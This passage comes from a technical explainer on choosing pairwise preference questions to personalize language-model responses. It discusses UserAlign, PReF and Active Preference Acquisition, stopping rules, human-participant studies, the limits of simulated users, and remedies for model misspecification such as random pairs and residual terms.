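where d is the number of features and t the number of answers. With 64 features, b starts at 662, while a single answer can change the difference in loss between two permitted weight vectors by at most 3. Since b also grows with t, the set cannot exclude any weight vector until the user has answered about 450 questions. Until then, the strongest rival is simply the response whose features are furthest from the current best's, whatever the user has said.

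### Treating every answer as correct

For practical use, Pădurean and colleagues assume that the user never makes a mistake, arguing that people have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one task. Each answer then eliminates the weights on the wrong side of its boundary, as in noise-free halving, and UserAlign searches only those that remain.

Under this assumption, a wrong answer permanently removes the user's true weights. Suppose Ana has picked lease answer A and then sees the pair with z = (0.1, −0.6). With her weights, she picks the less formal response 45% of the time. If she does, UserAlign discards every w whose ratio of conciseness to formality is below 6, including Ana's own weights, whose ratio is 4. A posterior would only lower the probability of those weights.

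If a later answer then indicates a ratio below 5, no useful weight vector fits all three answers. Pădurean and colleagues replace an empty confidence set with ŵ alone, but the zero vector technically satisfies every answer, so the set would usually shrink to that vector instead of becoming empty. In both cases the largest regret becomes zero, so UserAlign stops and returns the response that ŵ favors, even though the conflict means that one of the answers was probably wrong.

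With many features, a contradiction like this is less likely, so a mistake can go unnoticed. If the user's favorite response loses one comparison by mistake, none of the remaining weight vectors ranks it first, and UserAlign will choose a different response. A user who errs on 5% of comparisons has a 38% chance of answering 19 questions without a mistake.

### UserAlign's tests with simulated users

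The main tests covered four kinds of request: what to cook, where to travel, images such as concept art for a video-game hero, and questions from an existing dataset called Domain Specific Preference (DSP). The first three had ten requests each, and DSP had 100. Each request had a pool of responses, 20 for text and 40 for images. Half were ordinary samples, and the rest were tailored to different interests, which made the pool more varied. For every request, GPT-4o-mini played three users, each from a short description, and chose between responses with its sampling temperature set to zero.

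The table gives the percentage of final responses that the simulated user preferred to the model's default response, with the average number of questions in brackets. Only the noisy version has the theoretical guarantees. The researchers capped every method at 199 questions.

| Method | Food | Travel | Images | DSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserAlign, ε = 0.5 | 100.0 (11.4) | 94.7 (11.6) | 86.0 (34.1) | 84.8 (5.0) |
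| UserAlign, ε = 0 | 98.7 (19.1) | 100.0 (20.7) | 94.7 (49.3) | 96.3 (21.1) |
| UserAlign, noisy version, ε = 0 | 84.7 (199) | 76.7 (199) | 59.3 (199) | 72.5 (199) |
| Random pairs | 88.7 (10) | 86.7 (10) | 68.0 (10) | 77.9 (10) |
| Random pairs | 92.0 (50) | 88.0 (50) | 84.0 (50) | 82.5 (50) |
| Random response | 54.0 (0) | 58.7 (0) | 40.7 (0) | 51.7 (0) |

With ε = 0, UserAlign did better on the text tasks after about 20 questions than random pairs did after 50. The noisy version did worse after 199 questions than random pairs did after ten, as expected if its confidence set excludes nothing.

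With 20 responses and 64 features, almost any ranking of the pool is consistent with some w, so the embedding rules out very little. When ε = 0, UserAlign can therefore stop only once every response except the one it returns has lost at least one comparison, which takes at least 19 questions unless some responses have identical features. In the ε = 0 row, it needed 19.1 on food. A knockout that ignored phi and kept the winner of each comparison would also take 19 questions, and would find the favorite of any consistent user. Pădurean and colleagues did not include that baseline, so these results do not show that the features helped when ε = 0.

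The evidence that choosing questions helps is better for a larger pool. With 1,000 food responses, a knockout tournament would need 999 questions. After five questions, UserAlign's responses beat the default 86.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for random pairs. The figures were 90.7% and 76.0% after ten questions, and 96.7% and 82.7% after 20.

The simulated users suit UserAlign's assumption because a model at temperature zero rarely gives different answers about the same pair. Pădurean and colleagues also tested Bradley-Terry users in a simple food domain with two features, spiciness and how plant-based a dish is, and report that UserAlign still outperformed the alternatives. The next section covers their study with human participants.

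### When one answer improves many responses

Twenty questions are a lot to answer for one dinner suggestion, and UserAlign asks them again for the next prompt because it treats each prompt separately. With shared reward functions, an answer about w can improve every later response, so a question that isn't worth the user's effort for today's response alone may be worth it over a month.

A question that has no value now can gain some if its answer is reused on later prompts. In the opening example, comparing a formal response with a casual one was worth nothing because the formal one was always better. On a later prompt, the casual response might have another advantage known to be worth 2 points to this user. The best choice then depends on whether the formality weight is 0.5 or 6, and the same question is worth 0.28. A system that expects many varied prompts therefore has more reason to use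 information gain, or V-optimal design if it can list typical future prompts.

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for web agents that book travel, shop and schedule meetings for the same person over time. The agents ask for stated preferences, such as an aisle or window seat, instead of showing pairs. The value of a question is its expected benefit over all the remaining tasks, minus a one-time penalty for the user's effort and loss of privacy. In the paper's example, asking about a preference carries a penalty of 0.15 and improves each task that uses the preference by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task will never ask. But over four such tasks the benefit is 0.20, so asking once gains 0.05 overall.

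Active Preference Acquisition (APA) estimates the benefit of learning a missing preference by running the agent's decision procedure on sample tasks with and without that preference, then multiplying by the expected frequency of each type of task. The test used 180 synthetic users, each with 27 attributes, who answered most questions exactly and truthfully. The table shows averages over ten tasks. The oracle has access to both the future tasks and the user's hidden answers.

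| Policy | Questions | Task utility | Utility after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Value for the current task | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| APA | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Oracle | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

APA's lead over the rule that values only the current task is small here, and falls just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The lead depends on the number of tasks, with APA 0.01 behind for one task and 0.18 ahead for 20. With 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences that were worth asking about and within the agent's question budget were worth asking about only because the answers could be reused in later tasks. APA asked about 80% of these preferences, the current-task rule asked about 5%, and the oracle asked about 45%.

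APA therefore asks more than the oracle would, and 39% of the preferences it asked about brought no benefit within the ten tasks. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the oracle can skip any question whose answer would only confirm what the agent already assumes. The agent's forecast of future tasks also did not help, since assuming that every type of task was equally likely gave the same result.

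The oracle never asked about a reuse-dependent preference before the first task that needed it, though it was set to wait when asking early and asking late were equally good. Waiting has a further advantage for a system that shows pairs, because the user can then compare two answers to a question they really asked. Wang and colleagues' calculation would need some adjustment for pairs. A stated seat preference settles the matter at once, but a choice between two responses only shifts the posterior, and it may take several choices to change the response.

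### When to stop

**A fixed number of questions** is the simplest stopping rule, and most experiments on choosing pairs use one. Users know in advance how much effort to expect. But the number needed varies. With ε = 0.5, UserAlign averaged five questions on DSP and 34 on images. A fixed number also makes users keep answering after their tastes are clear.

A **posterior width** rule adapts to the user's answers by stopping when the largest zᵀ Sigma z, or another measure of uncertainty, falls below a threshold. It still asks about directions where uncertainty doesn't affect the response. In the opening example, the standard deviation is 2.75 for the formality weight and 0.8 for the conciseness weight, so the rule would keep asking about formality even though the choice depends on conciseness. It can also ask decisive users the most questions, because their consistent answers leave the length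 of w uncertain, although their best response is often the easiest to find.

**Value** compares the benefit of asking with its cost. Stopping when the next question has no value can end too early, as in the example where only two answers together could change the response. A safer test uses the value of knowing w exactly,

E[max w·phi(x, y)] − max w̄·phi(x, y),

which no number of further questions can exceed. It is easy to estimate from posterior samples: find the best response for each sampled w, average their rewards, and subtract the expected reward of the current best response. If the result, added up over the responses that would benefit, is less than the cost of one more question, the system should stop. If it is more, another question may or may not be worthwhile, and the system can check the value of the next one or two.

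UserAlign's rule is the worst-case version of this test. It needs no prior, but a single unlikely w can keep the system asking questions. Average regret gives such a w little weight, so it suits a system that already has a posterior.

Stopping by value is difficult because someone has to decide how much reward a user's time is worth. Wang and colleagues set their own penalties for asking questions, and removing these penalties from APA's decisions increased its questions by 79% and lowered its utility after penalties by 0.26. Until researchers measure how much a comparison burdens real users, a value test is best combined with a modest limit on questions and a button to skip them. The limit also protects users when phi or the noise model is wrong, since the system would then misjudge what it could still learn.

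## Tests with real people and failures of the model's assumptions

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated users. Researchers have tried PReF, UserAlign and the method for personalizing app screens on real people, but only the UserAlign study had a group that answered random questions. The other two studies can show that users liked a personalized system, but not that choosing the questions helped.

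### PReF with graduate students and postdocs

Shenfeld and colleagues recruited volunteer graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, with a focus on science and engineering. The main text gives 28 participants, while the appendix breaks down the results for 25.

Each participant compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 pairs and used the answers to estimate the person's weights. The last 15 prompts were random, and each pair compared GPT-4o's default response with PReF's choice for that person. Participants did not know that the two halves had different purposes. They could also answer "neither", which counted as a tie in the evaluation. The personalized responses had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

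PReF's test with real people measured personalization but not question selection, because every participant answered questions that the method chose. Fifteen random questions might have worked as well. The evidence that answers to 15 chosen questions are better than answers to 40 random ones therefore still comes only from simulated users.

Even as a test of personalization, the study lacks a useful control. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it rewrite its default response in many styles and picked the rewrite that best matched the person's weights. Some styles may appeal to nearly everyone. Picking the rewrite that best matched average weights instead would have shown how much of the 67% came from fitting the individual.

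The result is still encouraging, because the shared reward functions were useful for real people even though they came from GPT-4o's role-play. Some participants preferred the personalized response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. This variation makes the interval about twice as wide as 420 independent comparisons would give.

### UserAlign with paid participants

Pădurean and colleagues recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant answered 10 questions about one food request or 20 about one image request. The questions were chosen either by UserAlign or at random. Half the participants answered according to their own tastes, and half played a persona from a short description. They then compared the selected response with the model's default, without knowing which method had produced it.

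The table gives the percentage of final responses that participants preferred to the default. Each figure for random questions or UserAlign comes from 120 people. The intervals in the last column follow from the reported standard errors.

| Task and tastes | Random response | Random questions | UserAlign | UserAlign's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, own | 43.8 | 76.7 | 85.8 | 9.1 (−0.8 to 19.0) |
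| Food, persona | 44.2 | 78.3 | 89.2 | 10.9 (1.6 to 20.2) |
| Images, own | 42.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 | 3.2 (−6.8 to 13.2) |
| Images, persona | 46.9 | 81.5 | 90.0 | 8.5 (−0.3 to 17.3) |

UserAlign's lead averages 7.9 points over the four rows, with an interval from 3.2 to 12.7, so choosing the questions probably helped. For people using their own tastes, the average lead is 6.2 points, but the interval includes zero. Most of the improvement came from asking questions at all. On food, random questions raised the win rate by 33 points, and choosing the questions added another nine.

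Part of the lead could also come from familiarity. UserAlign includes its current best response in every comparison, so by the end a participant may have picked the final response several times already, and may pick it again to be consistent. The study also covers only one request at a time, with a general-purpose embedding, so it doesn't show how effectively chosen questions teach a system weights it can reuse on other prompts.

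### Personalized app screens

The online study by Peng and colleagues had 12 participants, aged 25 to 32, from the researchers' own institution. They described their tastes in writing and answered eight chosen comparisons. GPT-5.2 then generated screens for 20 new requests, and the participants compared four ways of producing the final screen:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| No information about the user | 41.25% |
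| One screen generated from the written description | 47.5% |
| Best of 16 such screens, picked by a language model using the description | 50.9% |
| Best of the same 16, picked by the learned preference model | 60.35% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods chose from the same candidates. They picked the same screen in only 23 of 240 cases. The learned model did better overall, but it beat the other method on only 12 of the 20 requests, so its advantage may depend a good deal on the request.

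The study had no group that was asked random questions, and no condition that used the learned model before the user had answered any questions. The second omission matters more because the eight answers had improved the model's accuracy by less than a point in offline tests, so the judgments of earlier users may explain nearly all of the model's lead.

### Why simulated users make selection look better

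Real people do not always repeat their choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), and in 17 of the 29 comparisons where their first preference had been slight (59%).

If every pair had the same chance of a reversal, 68% agreement would mean that people pick the response they generally favor about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An answer with a 20% error rate provides at most 0.28 bits of information, so narrowing 1,000 candidate weight vectors to one would take about 36 questions instead of the ten needed if answers had no errors. These estimates are rough because the sample was tiny and people are probably more consistent within one session than over three days.

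*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found a similar problem in larger, widely used datasets, with systematic inconsistencies in how the same person rated similar prompts. Some of these may be reasonable, since similar prompts can call for different answers. Peng and colleagues found much more stability. Their participants kept 92.7% of their earlier choices when asked to explain them, but they could see what they had chosen, which presumably encouraged them to stand by it.

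By contrast, language models playing personas at temperature zero rarely change their answers, and the synthetic users of Barreto and colleagues never do, because a formula determines every choice. Each of their answers can provide a full bit of information, so ten answers reveal much more about a user's reward weights than ten answers from a person would.

Other experiments even draw the answers from the same model that the system is fitting. AMPLe's users and the Bradley-Terry users in one of UserAlign's tests were simulated this way. Such tests are useful for checking that a method works when its assumptions hold, but they favor active selection over random questions, because active selection uses the model both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers.

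Simulated people may also differ too little from one another. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) had language models predict where people would first click in an interface. When the models played one persona at a time, the personas chose only 1.16 different options on average, far less variety than real participants showed. If a set of reward functions comes from role-played users who are also too similar, a few bases will seem to cover everyone.

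*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) warns that simulated experiments can also be confounded. A short persona leaves most of a person's traits unstated, and the language model may fill them in differently depending on the question. Two selection methods that choose different questions would then be tested on slightly different users.

The UserAlign study ran its food task with both simulated users and people using their own tastes. After ten random questions, the selected response beat the default 88.7% of the time with simulated users and 76.7% with people. UserAlign reached 100% with simulated users after about 11 questions and 85.8% with people after ten. Its lead over random questions was similar in the two groups, at 11 and 9 points, but it performed much worse with people. On images, 20 random questions worked about as well with people as in simulation.

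Simulation could also understate the value of personalization. Barreto and colleagues used reward models in place of individuals, and each reward model averages the tastes of many raters. They expect their method's advantage to grow with real people, who differ more from one another. That is plausible, but a reward model also answers with perfect consistency, so their argument doesn't extend to how many questions a person would have to answer.

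### A taste that the bases leave out

Suppose the shared reward functions cover conciseness and formality, but Carla cares only about worked examples. In every pair she sees, only the longer response has an example. She picks the longer response in nine of ten comparisons. If the responses in each pair differ by 1 in conciseness and the prior is N(0, 1), the Laplace approximation gives her weight on conciseness a mean of −1.24 and a standard deviation of 0.60.

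The system now assigns a fairly high probability to Carla disliking concise responses. On the next prompt, none of the available responses has an example, and the system gives her the longest one, which she has to read for no benefit.

More answers of the same kind would narrow her posterior further around the wrong weight, whatever the reason for her choices. The posterior is conditional on phi, so its width doesn't indicate whether the bases cover her taste.

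Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the PReF participants who were indifferent may have had tastes outside the small set of attributes behind the bases. Adding bases helps only up to a point, however. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, the shared model can turn into a separate reward model for each training rater, which would be of little use for a new user.

### Tastes that depend on the task or change over time

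Using a single w for each person means assuming that they weigh qualities the same way on every prompt. Ana might want short answers on her phone but full detail when she checks a contract. If her weight on conciseness is 2 for half of the prompts and −2 for the other half, her choices will split about evenly between shorter and longer answers. The system's estimate of the weight will settle near zero and become more certain with more data, wrongly implying that she doesn't care about length when she cares a lot.

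The written reasons that Peng and colleagues collected suggest that some tastes are more consistent across prompts than others. They scored each participant's reasons on four dimensions and correlated the scores from one half of the prompts with those from the other half. The median correlation was 0.92 for readability against visual polish, 0.84 for simplicity against completeness, 0.68 for the use of images, and 0.53 for light or dark themes. Only 7 to 13 participants gave enough reasons to score, and what people write about is not the same as how they choose. The participants also cited different qualities for different apps, such as the legibility of the font in a reading app.

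One solution is to give each type of task its own weights, centered on the user's overall w. An answer about a contract then gives a lot of information about the user's weights for contracts and a little about their weights for other tasks. Ten answers are enough to do this for two or three types of task at most.

Change over time is harder to study. The three-day retest can't distinguish people whose tastes changed from people who were unsure both times, because either would lower the agreement between the two sets of answers.

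### Noise that the Bradley-Terry model misses

In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a mistake depends only on w·z. With Ana's weights of 4 and 1, the pairs z = (0.1, 0) and z = (0.5, −1.6) both have w·z = 0.4, so the model predicts that she will pick the first response 60% of the time in each. But the responses in the first pair are nearly identical, and she may not notice any difference. In the second pair, she has to accept a larger loss of formality to get a large gain in conciseness, and her choice may depend on which quality she thinks of first.

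Peng and colleagues recorded signs of such variation. Some choices took seconds and others much longer. When participants called one screen much better, they agreed with the majority on 77.7% of judgments, compared with 66.9% when their preference was weaker. Agreement with other people is only indirect evidence of reliability. A system that uses strength ratings also needs to learn how each person uses the scale, because the share of weaker ratings ranged from 6% for one participant to 99.5% for another.

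Order is another source of error. A person would find it tedious to judge every pair in both orders, as GPT-4o did for Shenfeld and colleagues, so a system can randomize the order instead and, if the effect is large, add a constant to the model:

P(user prefers the first response) = sigmoid(w·z + b).

With b = 0.4, a user who is indifferent picks the first response 60% of the time. If the system always put the response it currently rates highest first, instead of randomizing the order, it would count this bias as evidence that the response is good.

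Tired users may stop reading and choose arbitrarily, even when one response suits them much better. A floor on the error rate, like AMPLe's, keeps a single careless answer from moving the estimate very far. With a floor of 10%, a choice to which the sigmoid assigns a probability of 98% gets 88% instead. In PReF's study, tiredness would have affected the evaluation most, because the evaluation always came last.

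### How choosing questions can make a wrong model worse

Asking about unusual pairs does no harm if the model is correct, because the same w explains every choice. Otherwise, the best-fitting w depends on which pairs the system asked about.

Suppose a user likes responses of medium length. Their reward is 12c(1 − c), where c is conciseness from 0 to 1, so it peaks at 0.5. Ordinary responses to this user's prompts have a conciseness between 0.1 and 0.5. In that range the reward rises with conciseness, and the user picks the response at 0.5 over the one at 0.1 about 87% of the time. But the system's model assumes that the reward is linear, w × c.

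A selection rule will choose the most extreme pair, one response with c = 1 and another with c = 0, because it has the largest feature difference. The user likes these two responses equally little. The table shows the result of ten answers to each kind of pair, computed with the Laplace approximation and the prior N(0, 1).

| Pair | Times the user picks the more concise response | Estimated w | Standard deviation |
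|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0.5 against 0.1) | 9 of 10 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Extreme (1 against 0) | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.53 |

The extreme pairs give a more confident estimate that is useless for ordinary responses. The even split also keeps the estimate at zero, where the extreme pair still scores highest, so the system keeps asking about it. Random questions would have included ordinary pairs and revealed the preference.

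Carla's case can get worse in the same way. The pairs that differ most in length are often those where only one response has room for an example, so selecting for a difference in length also selects for a difference in the quality that the bases omit.

Statisticians call this active learning bias. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues show that model misspecification predicts the bias and study how the bias varies with the degree of misspecification. They also find that models that assume noisier observations suffer less from it. In the conciseness example, doubling the temperature would raise the standard deviation for the extreme pairs from 0.53 to 0.78. The system would then be less confident in its mistaken estimate, but it would still rank the extreme pair first.

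The title of *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) lists three requirements for active learning when the model is wrong. The rules described earlier mostly select for informativeness. Pairs are representative if they resemble those the user will encounter later. The extreme pair above is highly informative under the model but not at all representative.

Some mismatch between the questions and later use is unavoidable, because language models change. Peng and colleagues note that an updated model may produce different screens for the same request, and so new trade-offs for users. There is some evidence that learned weights can still work after such a change. Barreto and colleagues fitted weights to 30 examples per user and then used them to choose among up to 40 responses from other language models. Responses chosen with the personal weights were still better than those chosen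 with the shared reward, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. But the users were synthetic and the 30 examples were random, so this test provides little evidence about weights learned from extreme pairs.

### Checks and remedies

**Including random pairs** is the simplest safeguard. If two or three of every ten pairs are ordinary responses to ordinary prompts, the system has some representative data to fit. Random pairs are also the best test of the fit, because selected pairs are often ones with nearly even predicted odds, where even an accurate model would be wrong almost half the time.

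To test itself on held-out answers, the system only needs to record its prediction before the user chooses. It can then add the answer to the fit, so no data is wasted. If the shared reward predicts a user's answers to randomly chosen comparisons better than the personal weights do, the system should return to the shared reward for that user.

With one person, such a test has little power. Suppose a system's expected accuracy is 80% on a user's answers to randomly chosen comparisons, but its predictions are really no better than a coin toss. Flagging users with two or fewer correct predictions out of five would detect this failure half the time, and would wrongly flag 6% of users for whom the 80% figure is right. With 15 answers and a threshold of nine or fewer correct predictions, the detection rate rises to 85%, with about the same rate of false alarms. Developers can learn more by pooling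 answers across users. Three such answers from each of 1,000 people would show fairly precisely whether the predictions are accurate overall, and on which kinds of prompt they fail.

**A residual term** accounts for qualities that the bases don't capture. The reward becomes w·phi plus an unknown residual for each response. Independent residuals have about the same effect as a higher temperature. A more realistic model gives similar responses similar residuals, for example by using a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) on a text embedding.

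In Carla's case, all ten pairs differ in the same way, so they share one residual. Suppose the residual difference has the same prior as her weight on conciseness, N(0, 1). Her answers depend only on the sum of the two, so the variance of the weight can't fall below 0.5 however many answers she gives. This gives the system a reason to try a different kind of pair. A population prior doesn't have this effect, because it covers only weights on the existing bases.

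**A "neither" option** spares users from guessing. To use these answers, the system can set a threshold δ that the reward difference has to overcome:

P(first) = sigmoid(w·z − δ), P(second) = sigmoid(−w·z − δ),

with "neither" taking the remaining probability. With δ = 1, a user who is indifferent answers "neither" 46% of the time. When w·z = 3, the figure falls to 10%, so several such answers on pairs that should have been easy suggest that the weights or the bases are wrong. It also helps to have separate buttons for "about the same" and "both bad". The first says something about w, while the second may only mean that the system generated poor responses.

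People may use a neutral answer to avoid thinking. Peng and colleagues left it out for a similar reason, so that every comparison would show which option the person preferred. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* included a neutral answer but tested its models only on pairs where participants had called one response much better, because weaker preferences were too inconsistent.

**Discounting old answers** lets the estimate follow a change in the user's taste. The system multiplies each answer's term in the loss by a factor that shrinks with age. If each new answer multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9, 20 answers carry the weight of about nine fresh ones, and the total can never exceed ten. This loses a lot of information when users answer so few questions. Discounting by date, for example by halving an answer's weight every six months, keeps answers from a single session at nearly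 equal weight.

How quickly a system should discount old answers depends on how quickly tastes change, which it can estimate by asking about a few old pairs again. If people contradict themselves as often after ten minutes as after six months, the contradictions are noise, and discounting old answers would only lose useful information.
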